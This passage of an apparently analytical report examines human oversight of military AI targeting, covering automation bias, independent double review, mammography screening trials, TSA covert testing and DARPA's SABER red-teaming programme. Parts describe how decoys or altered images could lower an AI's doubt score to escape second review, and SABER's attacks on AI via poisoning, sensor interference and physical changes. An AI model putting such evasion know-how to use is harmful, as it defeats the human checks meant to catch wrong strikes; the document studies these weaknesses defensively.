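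People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30, so the share missed rose from 15% to 34%. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off, so the result needs repeating with more people.

Participants paired with the robot spent as long on each board as the others and uncovered as much of it. They also reported similar effort and felt just as responsible. The researchers suggest that these participants looked at the defects without fully taking them in. If that is right, a supervisor who monitors review times would not notice the problem.

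The robot still improved the overall result. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and if people left those marks in place, the average of 3.3 they added brought the total to 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. Software can thus make average results much better while people become worse at catching its errors, which are what an enemy would try to exploit.

A second person doesn't necessarily solve this. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone, all students, on a simulated flight. The experiment came from the same research as a 2000 paper on whether crews make fewer automation-bias errors than individuals. An automated aid gave the students instructions for responding to events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

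The aid gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed 3.25 of them on average. They also missed 1.85 of six events that the aid failed to announce. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. If two people had checked each wrong instruction independently, and either could refuse it, a pair would have followed only about 1.8 of the six.

The crews were far from independent, however. Both members could see the same aid, one pressed all the buttons, and the other also had multiplication problems to do. The experiment is good evidence against simply seating a colleague beside the reviewer, but it provides little evidence about two people who judge separately.

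Training helped more than adding a second person did. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the screen. The training result is more hopeful than the review quoted earlier, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, but participants with this training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

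### What independence requires

The first condition is that neither reviewer knows the other's verdict, but busy people tend to drop it. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose before giving it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that compliance can exceed 90% while only about 1% of checks are fully independent. Often the check is "primed", meaning the second nurse already knows what answer to expect.

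*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls such checks "performative at best". One nurse, asked about rechecking an unchanged dose, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An analyst revalidating an old target could easily reason the same way.

Even if software hides the first reviewer's verdict, the second reviewer can infer it if the command passes on only approved nominations. The command would have to send on rejected nominations as well. It should also hide the first reviewer's name, since Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and armies have steeper hierarchies than hospitals.

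Each reviewer should also write down an answer and the reasons for it, in a file the other can't open, before the two discuss the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring people to document their reasons for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. With two reviewers, such an audit would show whether both approvals depend on the same piece of evidence.

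Individual scoring has the most direct experimental support of any condition, because pairs regained their advantage in Cymek's 2018 experiments when their members expected personal feedback. Injected test targets can provide the scores. If both reviewers judge the same false nominations, supervisors can also compare the share that both miss with the roughly 4% expected if their errors were independent. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 8% would take roughly 230 such tests. A ten-person unit that reviewed everything twice, with one test in every 34 nominations, would need about 32 working days to run that many.

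Giving the two reviewers different data offers the most protection against deception, though none of these experiments tested this. If one reviewer judges a camera image and the other a radar image, a decoy has to look real in both images. However, a second sensor may not be available, or may show too little to identify a real target, in which case the reviewer who relies on it will block more valid targets.

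Reviewing everything twice also halves a unit's capacity. Ten reviewers who can each make 50 judgements a day could handle 250 nominations instead of 500. A command without enough staff could limit second reviews to the nominations with the greatest likely harm and a random sample of the others, as suggested earlier for long reviews.

The size of these effects is only a rough guide for commands. The participants were mostly students working for course credit or about €20, and no mistake could hurt anyone. Trained analysts with lives at stake might behave differently. Nobody in the experiments was trying to fool both partners, either. The letters and defects just happened to be hard to see, whereas an enemy who knows about the second reviewer will look for deceptions that work on two people.

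### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

European law has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd to a watch list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the AI Act's text on human oversight, nobody may act on such a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore block action on a match by declining to confirm it, as in the second row of the first table.

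The rule in paragraph 5 does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, or the two to use different data or receive individual scores. Two officers could arguably satisfy it by comparing the same blurred photograph with the same suggested name. The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

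The AI Act does not cover target review, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that negotiators had widened the military exemption in a 2022 draft. A European army that wanted two independent reviewers for each nomination would need its own rule or one from its national parliament.

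## Double reading of mammograms and the MASAI trial

Breast screening is probably the largest working system of second reviewers. In European programmes, two trained readers, usually radiologists, normally examine each woman's mammograms and recall her for more tests if they see signs of cancer. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the United Kingdom alone carries out more than 2 million of these examinations a year, while the United States normally uses one reader. A recall corresponds to an objection in target review, and a missed cancer corresponds to approving a false nomination.

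### What the second reader adds

In blinded double reading, the second reader can't see the first one's decision. English screening software can show the word "Entered" in place of that decision, but this setting is optional. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that only 34% of 1.12 million women had a blinded second reader. When the two readers disagree about recalling a woman, some programmes always recall her, while others leave the decision to a third reader (arbitration) or a group discussion (consensus).

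The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pool earlier comparisons of single reading with double reading followed by arbitration or consensus. Per 100,000 mammograms, double reading found 37 more cancers (497 against 460), and 48 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. It also led to 482 more recalls, though that difference could be due to chance. The benefit was larger where readers had less experience. All but one of the studies used film instead of digital images, so the Commission's experts gave double reading only a conditional recommendation.

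Two later studies of digital mammograms suggest that the rule for settling disagreements between readers matters a great deal. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screenings in the south of the Netherlands, where either reader could recall a woman. In the English data, a third reader or a group settled each disagreement. The table covers only women with a blinded second reader.

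| Programme | Cancers found by first reader | Cancers found by whole process | Recalls by first reader | Recalls by whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, every disputed case recalled | 616 | 698 (+13%) | 2,928 | 3,540 (+21%) |
| England, disputes settled by others | 3,066 | 3,355 (+9%) | 19,456 | 15,149 (−22%) |

The English process found more cancers than the first reader alone and still recalled fewer women, because arbitrators dismissed most of the disputed recalls. The published figures imply that the two readers disagreed about some 13,700 women and that only about a quarter of those were recalled. (The share could be somewhat higher, since some centres also reviewed recalls on which both readers agreed.)

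If one of two reviewers notices that a launcher is a dummy, an arbitrator who looks at the same picture may be fooled as the other reviewer was, and overrule the correct answer. A command should therefore give the arbitrator new evidence, such as another image. Arbitrators would also be much busier than in England, where readers disagreed on the mammograms of 3.6% of women. Two reviewers like the strict one in the earlier examples would disagree on 22% of nominations. At ten minutes a case, that is about 36 hours of arbitration for every 1,000 nominations.

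The Dutch results also give a rough idea of how often two readers miss the same cancer. Besides the cancers in the table, the staff who took the images flagged six, and 162 appeared later. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have seen 20% to 30% of such later cancers on the previous mammogram. If that holds here and the two readers were equally good, each missed 16% to 18% of the visible cancers, and both missed the same 5% to 7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 3%. The correlation *ρ* in the earlier formula for joint misses is therefore roughly 0.2 to 0.3, even though neither reader knew the other's answer. It may be higher for good decoys.

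The evidence on hiding the first reader's verdict is mixed. In England, when the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, the second did so in 2.3% of cases either way. English second readers thus seem to have copied decisions to recall but not decisions to clear. An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues describe, suggests that second readers copied decisions to clear, which is more dangerous. Screening there found 83% of cancers when the first verdict was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

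Neither study assigned blinding at random. In England, first readers had no verdict to copy, yet they too recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Hiding the verdict takes almost no effort, though, so a command could adopt it without waiting for better evidence.

### Choosing who gets a second reader

A reading takes only 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission, but double reading doubles the staff time. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which examinations need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned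 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading, and later excluded 19.

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work. Leaving aside discussions of disputed cases, this implies that two radiologists read about 12% of examinations.

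| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years after her last one. They are a useful measure because they depend on later diagnoses rather than the readers' judgement, but they include cancers that grew after the screening as well as those the readers overlooked.

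The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this criterion. It did not establish that AI-supported reading lowers the rate, because the confidence interval includes both a fall of about a third and a rise of 18%.

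The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but part of it may come from finding cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Finding these raises sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet the totals were 420 with AI and 355 without. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra detections were a genuine benefit, since most of the tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

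MASAI also changed both how second readers were assigned and whether images were marked, so its results can't separate the two effects. The marks may have helped single readers find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught, so a command that copied only the assignment rule might do worse. According to ecancer, the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Supporting evidence from elsewhere is limited, since 11 of the 13 studies in the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* were simulations on past data.

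### An equivalent of interval cancers

In target review, the closest equivalent to an interval cancer is a strike later found to have hit a civilian object or a decoy. A command could count these strikes per 1,000 approvals to estimate how often its reviewers approve wrong targets. Unlike injected tests, the count could include deceptions that nobody on the staff had thought of.

Collecting it would be much harder than in medicine. A woman with symptoms has good reason to see a doctor, but an enemy whose decoy drew a missile wants the attacker to believe the target was real. The explosion destroys much of the evidence, and the site is usually in enemy hands. The attacker may also be slow to finish its damage assessment, as the US military was at Minab. Outside groups such as Airwars track civilian deaths but not wasted missiles, so the count would probably miss many decoys.

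The number of known errors would also be small. MASAI needed about 106,000 women and 175 interval cancers to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. A unit that approves two false nominations in every 1,000 would have to process about 87,500 nominations to find 175 errors, even if it discovered every one. The known errors would therefore be more useful for finding out why errors happen than for comparing two ways of reviewing.

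Screening researchers already have a method for judging whether a missed cancer was visible earlier. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and classified each as a true negative, minimal signs or a false negative. After a strike on the wrong target, a command could do the same with the exact file the reviewer saw. A playground visible in the picture would count as a miss, but a school that moved into the building after approval would not, because the reviewer could not have known about it. People who know the outcome tend to see too many warning signs, so the command should mix in files from strikes that hit the right target.

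### When the deception lowers the score

MASAI's rule works only if the examinations that need a second reader get high scores, which is uncertain even when no one is trying to deceive the software. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader, although many of their cancers were probably not yet visible.

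Deliberate changes to an image can lower the score much further. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained one model to diagnose breast cancer and another to remove signs of cancer from mammograms. The diagnostic model had correctly identified 44 cancers, but after the alterations it classified 42 of them as negative. If its output had determined which cases got a second reader, those 42 would not have had one. Five breast-imaging specialists, asked only whether images were real, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. The diagnostic model was already weak, missing 30 of 74 cancers on unaltered images. A second reader might not have helped much, since the alterations removed the signs a reader would look for.

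For target review, the comparable score would measure doubt about a nomination. A decoy that fools the software would get a low score, so there would be no second reviewer who might reject it. As with review times based on the software's confidence, the decoy would get the least scrutiny, even if the enemy didn't know the rule existed.

### Assignment by chance or by consequence

The alternatives suggested earlier, choosing at random and choosing by likely harm, don't depend on the software's score. Breast screening has a precedent for such a rule. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, modelled a programme in which only women attending for the first time got two readers.

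No published test compares these rules for target review, so the table is based on invented figures. In all but the first and last rows, 120 of every 1,000 nominations get a second reviewer, which takes 44% less work than reviewing everything twice, the same saving as in MASAI. As in the earlier examples, the table assumes that one reviewer catches 80% of ordinary errors and 44% of good decoys. It also assumes that reviewers' misses are independent and that one objection blocks a nomination. The doubt score sends 87% of ordinary errors to a second reviewer but no good decoys. The 120 most dangerous nominations account for half of the possible civilian deaths, and false nominations are spread evenly.

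| Who gets a second reviewer | Ordinary errors caught | Good decoys caught | Possible deaths from good decoys prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 44% | 44% |
| Highest doubt scores | 94% | 44% | 44% |
| A random 12% | 82% | 47% | 47% |
| Greatest possible harm | 82% | 47% | 56% |
| Everyone | 96% | 69% | 69% |

The doubt score captures most of the benefit of reviewing everything twice when the errors are ordinary, but it adds nothing against good decoys. Random assignment adds little protection at this scale, because an enemy can accept a 12% chance of a second look. It is more valuable as a measurement, because the errors second reviewers find in a random sample indicate what single reviewers miss elsewhere, including among nominations the software rates highly. The system should choose the random sample only after the first reviewer has answered, so that nobody knows beforehand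 which decisions a colleague will check.

Assigning second reviewers according to the expected harm of a strike prevents the most deaths for the same amount of work. An enemy can avoid the second review by placing decoys far from civilians, but striking such a decoy mostly wastes a missile. The rule's weak point is the estimate of harm. At Minab, an estimate based on the wrong file might not have triggered a second review. The estimate should come from sources other than the target file, such as maps of homes, schools and hospitals, though these can also be outdated or falsified.

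The software's flags can still be useful if they only ever add reviewers. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, two people read every mammogram, and the software then flagged some for an extra review (7.4% in live use). Over the whole project, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers (7%) and led to 70 more recalls. If a deception had lowered a woman's score, she could have missed the extra review, but two people would still have read her mammogram.

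That arrangement saves no work, but a command short of staff could adapt it by giving every nomination one reviewer and using the software's score only to add a second. If, of every 1,000 nominations, it sent 120 for a second review because of their consequences, 30 at random and up to 80 more that the software scored as doubtful, it would need at most 1,230 judgements instead of 2,000.

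## Covert tests at United States airport checkpoints

A command can learn how well its safeguards work together only by trying to get a deception past all of them. American airports probably have the longest public record of such attempts. In a covert test, a tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a gun or a simulated bomb through a working checkpoint, getting past the machines, the screeners and the procedures together. Military red teams do similar work but publish much less of it.

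### How a test runs

The fullest public description of these tests is *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Planners at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) write a scenario that specifies the item to be hidden, where to hide it, and whether it goes on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. They tell the airport's federal security director and the local police that testing is about to begin. The tester then joins the queue. If a machine raises an alarm, officers have to resolve it with a pat-down, a bag search or a test for traces of explosive. Afterwards the testers go over the result with the screeners. By law, a screener who fails may not do that task again until completing remedial training.

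Covert tests are scored by detection rate, the share of tests in which screening recognised the item and kept it out of the secure area. A projected-image test ends when the screener presses a button, so it measures only how well that person reads X-rays. In a covert test, the scanner must also register a real object, an officer must act on the suspicion, and the search must find the item. By this measure, the 2019 remark about the Minab school, which no one acted on, would count as a failure.

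Each covert test requires a trained tester to travel, so far fewer are run than tests with projected images. In fiscal year 2016, a TSA office ran 280 tests of one scenario, in which testers tried to get assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags through larger airports. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of up to about 6 percentage points.

### Sixty-seven failures in seventy attempts

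In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by teams from the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. Its sources were officials briefed on the inspector general's results. In one test the tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

Officials have never published the figure of 67 out of 70. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said the results were classified, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Tightens Airport Security After Screeners Fail Undercover Tests*. In a letter of April 2016, a congresswoman attributed the figure to the inspector general's report, but she may have taken it from the press. John Roth, the inspector general, did confirm that the results were poor. The Washington Times (2015) reported that he had tested eight airports, blamed technology, human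 error and the TSA's procedures, and found "layers of security simply missing". In Senate testimony, Roth (2016) called the results "troubling and disappointing". He said the tests took place in the summer of 2015, but ABC's report was out by June, so the 70 attempts may be only part of the official series.

Roth also said that the tests evaluated Automated Target Recognition software together with the screeners. This software marks suspicious spots on a passenger's body for an officer to check, a task quite similar to target review. However, the officer's dangerous mistake is dismissing a correct alarm, which lets a bomb through, rather than accepting a false one as in target review.

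If the press figure is right, the combined-system score, the share of deceptions that got past machine and people together, was 95.7%. The approximation used earlier for confidence intervals breaks down this close to 100%, but an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval from 88.0% to 99.1%. Chance alone can't explain the bad result. If the attempts covered all eight airports, at least five airports stopped nothing, because only three attempts were stopped in total.

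The interval doesn't reveal which part of the system failed. Suppose the machine misses a share *m* of the hidden items, officers wrongly clear a share *c* of the correct alarms, and nobody stops an item when the machine is silent. Then

share of items that get through = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

Very different checkpoints can produce the same score, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Items the machine misses | Correct alarms that officers clear | Items that get through |
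|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 96% |
| 95% | 14% | 96% |

The first checkpoint needs better searches, while the third needs a better scanner. Testers can tell them apart only if they record what happened at each stage. Target review likewise needs separate results for the software and the reviewers, because a combined score could hide a weakness in either.

The 96% miss rate comes from government testers who know the procedures and can pick items and hiding places that exploit them. A traveller with a forgotten pocketknife does neither, so the figure doesn't measure how often American checkpoints miss ordinary prohibited items. Success in the European covert tests described earlier depended heavily on difficulty, so nobody can tell whether American screeners were worse than European ones without knowing how difficult the American tests were. The result is more relevant to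 an enemy who studies the procedures, but it still covers only the tricks those testers chose. The tests also didn't count how many harmless passengers the same officers stopped, so they give no false alarm rate.

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports vulnerabilities in screener performance and equipment but gives no failure rate. International Airport Review reported that the chairman of the House homeland security committee called the classified briefing disturbing and that the inspector general made eight recommendations. Mass (2017), in a magazine article that relies on television reports, says screeners failed more than half of the tests. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, called the 2017 figures a dramatic improvement on the earlier 95% failure rate.

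That may be right, but the public record isn't enough to establish it. A fall from 96% to, say, 60% between two samples of 70 would be far too large to be chance. But easier items or different routes could produce it, and officials disclosed neither the items nor the routes.

### When screeners know about the test

The TSA's own tests gave misleadingly good results for years. In 2015 a contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running, and screeners did worse. The agency concluded that its earlier scores had probably been too high, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

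From 2016, the TSA had headquarters teams repeat some of the local tests as a check. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three six-month periods, local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters teams did, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable data. For checked luggage, the two sets of results agreed well enough.

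The auditors also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test the auditors saw and failed many of those run by headquarters teams. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and staff said he routinely did so. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because officials always used the same bag. About 80 local teams bought some of their own materials and built their own test items, so the difficulty of the tests varied from place to place.

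A separate TSA office, Inspection, took more care. Its testers had cover stories and couldn't return to an airport within a set period. They told the security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly once officers at one checkpoint know. Analysts threw out any result where the officer had faced the same item before. A command that placed real decoys in front of its own sensors would need similar rules, since one shift of reviewers will tell the next. It should also use testers from outside the unit, whose careers don't depend on the score.

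Local tests also left out likely attacks. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the lanes of PreCheck, a programme that gives vetted travellers a lighter, faster check. Only one of the 30 scenarios the agency planned for these tests in 2017 used a PreCheck lane. Officials had chosen the scenarios mainly on their judgement of which procedures screeners often got wrong, and had not consulted the risk assessment.

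The TSA eventually decided that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. According to GAO's record of the agency's response, the TSA introduced a replacement in March 2020 called Index Testing, which used specially trained teams and standard test items.

### Whether failures led to fixes

Covert tests protect passengers only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find. In 2015 the TSA created a process for this, and its Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, three of them in passenger or baggage screening. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. The agency had closed one case after two years, when an office changed its policy, and three others had waited four to seven months for anyone to take charge. After closing a case, Inspection ran follow-up covert tests only "in some cases". GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008)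 had already concluded that the TSA could better fix the weaknesses that covert tests found.

The diagnosis of failures was also weak. For each failure, testers had to choose one of three causes: the screener didn't know the procedure, performed it badly, or didn't consider it important. In most of the failures that the auditors watched, the testers chose the same cause, which they said they picked by default after ruling out the other two. A command that retrains reviewers based on such labels could easily address the wrong problem.

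The TSA did test one fix. An analysis in early 2016 found that X-ray operators repeatedly had trouble judging certain kinds of objects in cluttered images. In a pilot at a number of airports, the TSA asked passengers to take larger electronics and organic materials out of their bags to give officers a clearer image. Detection improved, and the agency extended the procedure nationwide. The change made threats easier to distinguish from harmless items, which telling officers to be more suspicious would probably not have done.

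In 2019 the TSA rewrote its rules for fixing weaknesses found in covert tests. Someone must now take responsibility for each weakness within 60 days, and senior officials review progress every quarter. GAO closed its recommendations based on these documents, which show that deadlines exist but not that testers have tried the original trick again and failed.

### The queues of spring 2016

Johnson responded quickly to the 2015 results, ordering new procedures, retraining for every officer and supervisor, equipment checks and more covert tests. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that he also reassigned the agency's acting head. The new administrator, Peter Neffenger, changed how officers resolve alarms and ended "managed inclusion", which sent some unvetted passengers through the faster PreCheck lanes. He said an analysis with the inspector general had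 found that the practice created an unacceptable risk.

By the following spring, some passengers were waiting for hours. An American Airlines executive told Congress that screening delays had made more than 70,000 of the airline's customers miss flights that year, according to Airwise's *Security Delays Cause 70,000 American Air Missed Flights* (2016). Nobody knows the total delay. The TSA's public figures came from travellers' reports and were generally unreliable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Waiting in Queue*.

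Officials disagreed about the cause of the long lines. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in May 2016, published as *Long Lines, Short Patience* (2017), the chairman, Michael McCaul, blamed a weak bureaucracy more than tighter security. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat, blamed a shortage of screeners. Neffenger named passenger growth, a smaller workforce and the "renewed focus on security" as significant contributors. He acknowledged he had expected the end of managed inclusion to send many more people to the standard lanes, which he didn't have the staff to run fully. The Congressional Research Service adds that more officers were quitting, fewer travellers than expected had joined PreCheck, and passengers were carrying more bags to avoid airline fees.

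None of these sources says how much of the delay came from tighter checks and how much from other causes, but some of the figures allow a rough comparison. Thompson gives 45,000 officers for 642 million passengers in fiscal year 2011 and 42,500 officers for an expected 740 million in 2016, which is a 22% rise in passengers per officer. Neffenger's figures, which start in 2013 and count only full-time staff, imply a rise of about 31%.

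The effect of ending managed inclusion on screening work depends on how many passengers changed lanes, which the same sources don't report. Neffenger said a PreCheck line moves almost twice as fast as a standard one. If one passenger in ten moved to a standard lane, total screening work would have risen by about 5% to 7%. More thorough alarm resolution would add an unknown amount of work.

Staffing and growth therefore look like the larger causes, but waiting time doesn't rise in proportion to work. In a simple model of one lane with random arrivals, if officers are busy for a share *u* of the time,

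average wait = time to screen one passenger × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

The table assumes that screening takes a minute and that officers start out busy 75% of the time. Tighter rules add 6% to the work for each passenger. Real checkpoints have several lanes and predictable rushes, so only the pattern in the table matters, not the exact numbers.

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes |
| Tighter rules only | about 4 minutes |
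| 22% more passengers per officer only | about 11 minutes |
| Both | about 34 minutes |

The same rules add one minute at a checkpoint with spare capacity and 23 minutes at one that is already overloaded. No fixed share of the delay can be attributed to the rules or to the overload, which may be why politicians blamed different causes for the same queues.

The best evidence that staffing could shorten the queues without weaker checks comes from Chicago's O'Hare airport. After waits there exceeded two hours, the TSA sent 58 new officers, made 100 part-time officers full-time, paid for more overtime, brought in dog teams and replaced the managers. Neffenger told the committee that the longest wait on the day before the hearing had been 15 minutes, despite more passengers. He did not mention a return to managed inclusion. One good day after several changes at once is weak evidence for any single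 change, but Neffenger said the earlier breakdown was preventable because the agency had known the surge was coming.

Nationally, Congress let the TSA cancel a planned cut of 1,600 officers and shift $34 million to hire 768 more and pay for overtime. The retained and new positions total about 2,400, or nearly 6% of the workforce. These positions supported growth as well as tighter checks, and Neffenger said he still needed more people. A command that plans to add a check to target review should first measure how busy its reviewers are, because a few extra seconds per nomination, though manageable in a quiet unit, could create a long backlog in a busy one.

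## DARPA's SABER programme and tests of people with machines

American forces are only beginning to build the means to run tests like the airport ones on military AI. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, announced a programme called SABER in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is meant to create a red team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic field conditions. The team could also measure whether the people supervising these machines notice the attacks, but the public documents contain very little about that.

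### Attacks that nobody had tried in the field

According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The claim covers only attacks aimed at the AI itself, since armies have fooled people with decoys for centuries. Researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the image and can often inspect the model's internal workings.

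DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may not hold in the field. There, the light and weather change, the sensor and the object both move, and the attacker may know nothing about the model. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper bound on how often an enemy's altered surfaces would fool target-recognition software, but the Pentagon doesn't know which of these surfaces work.

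Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, also thinks earlier testing was too narrow. He told SIGNAL Media, for *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that it had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, sensors, data links or training data.

### Who attacks what

Contractors develop the attacks and combine them in a toolkit. Other research teams supply vehicles and drones they have already built, and a government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses the damage. The attacks include physical changes to the surroundings, corrupted training data, electronic interference with sensors, and computer intrusion. Every attack must work through the AI. A red team may corrupt what a vehicle perceives so that it steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly.

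SABER has a ground exercise, in which the red team tries to slow a self-driving vehicle on its way to a destination, and an air exercise, in which it tries to make small rotary-wing drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each lasts nine months and contains four week-long experiments, the first of which uses existing tools to set a baseline. The red team receives no passwords or model files beforehand. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) for bidders adds that the experiments will compare different levels of access and test how stealthy an attack can be.

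SABER covers only discriminative AI, which classifies what a sensor detects. That includes software that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video, but not language models such as the one used inside Maven.

DARPA had planned to start SABER in November 2025. Contract records on HigherGov (2026) show an award, made after 51 bids, that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the solicitation's timetable counts from 1 February 2026, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. The baseline experiment and one further experiment would have taken place by the end of August 2026. Participants need DARPA's approval to publish anything, so results may reach the public late or only in part.

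### Whether SABER scores the operator

The programme's main measure is called AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (*θ*<sub>P</sub> × *P* + *θ*<sub>T</sub> × *T* + *θ*<sub>C</sub> × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle slowed from 10 to 8 metres a second has a *P* of 0.8. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each rescaled from zero to one. The weights, *θ*, add up to one. A higher score means a more effective red team, and DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

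The formula has no term for an operator or reviewer. When a bidder asked whether the systems were fully autonomous or had a person in the loop, DARPA replied that red-team effectiveness would depend on degrading the system and on "decisions made by a human on-the-loop". A person on the loop supervises a machine and can intervene, whereas a target reviewer is in the loop and must approve each action. The reply suggests that the operators' decisions count, but it omits who the operators are, what they see and how they will be scored.

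Any influence the operator has would presumably appear in *P*, through the vehicle's speed or the drone's success rate, but these are poor measures of human judgement. If a supervisor notices that a drone is about to strike a dummy launcher and calls it back, that is the best possible outcome for target review. Under a plain success rate, though, the mission could count as a failure and as a success for the red team. A supervisor who stops a vehicle because its picture of the road looks wrong would likewise lower its average speed.

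ARTE can also rise without more harm to the machine. With equal weights, an attack that leaves the vehicle 80% of its speed and has a time and cost of 0.5 each scores 1.67. If the red team cuts both time and cost to 0.24, the score rises to 2.34, which meets the 40% target even though the vehicle is no slower. Knowing how quickly and cheaply an enemy can attack is useful, since cheap attacks are easier to repeat, but ARTE doesn't measure the share of deceptions that get past the machine and people together.

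For the drones, the slides that Bastian (2025) presented to bidders list the mission failure rate as the numerator of *P*. Taken literally, this means that a successful attack would raise *P* and lower the red team's score. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem and is probably the one DARPA means to use.

### Two halves of a missing experiment

Academic research has not filled the gap either. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) examined how often the literature on attacks against AI considers people. They searched a public list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 for 15 terms related to people, which left 5,719. They then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, and checked the closest matches by hand. Only nine of the 9,275 papers, about 0.1%, engaged meaningfully with any of the topics.

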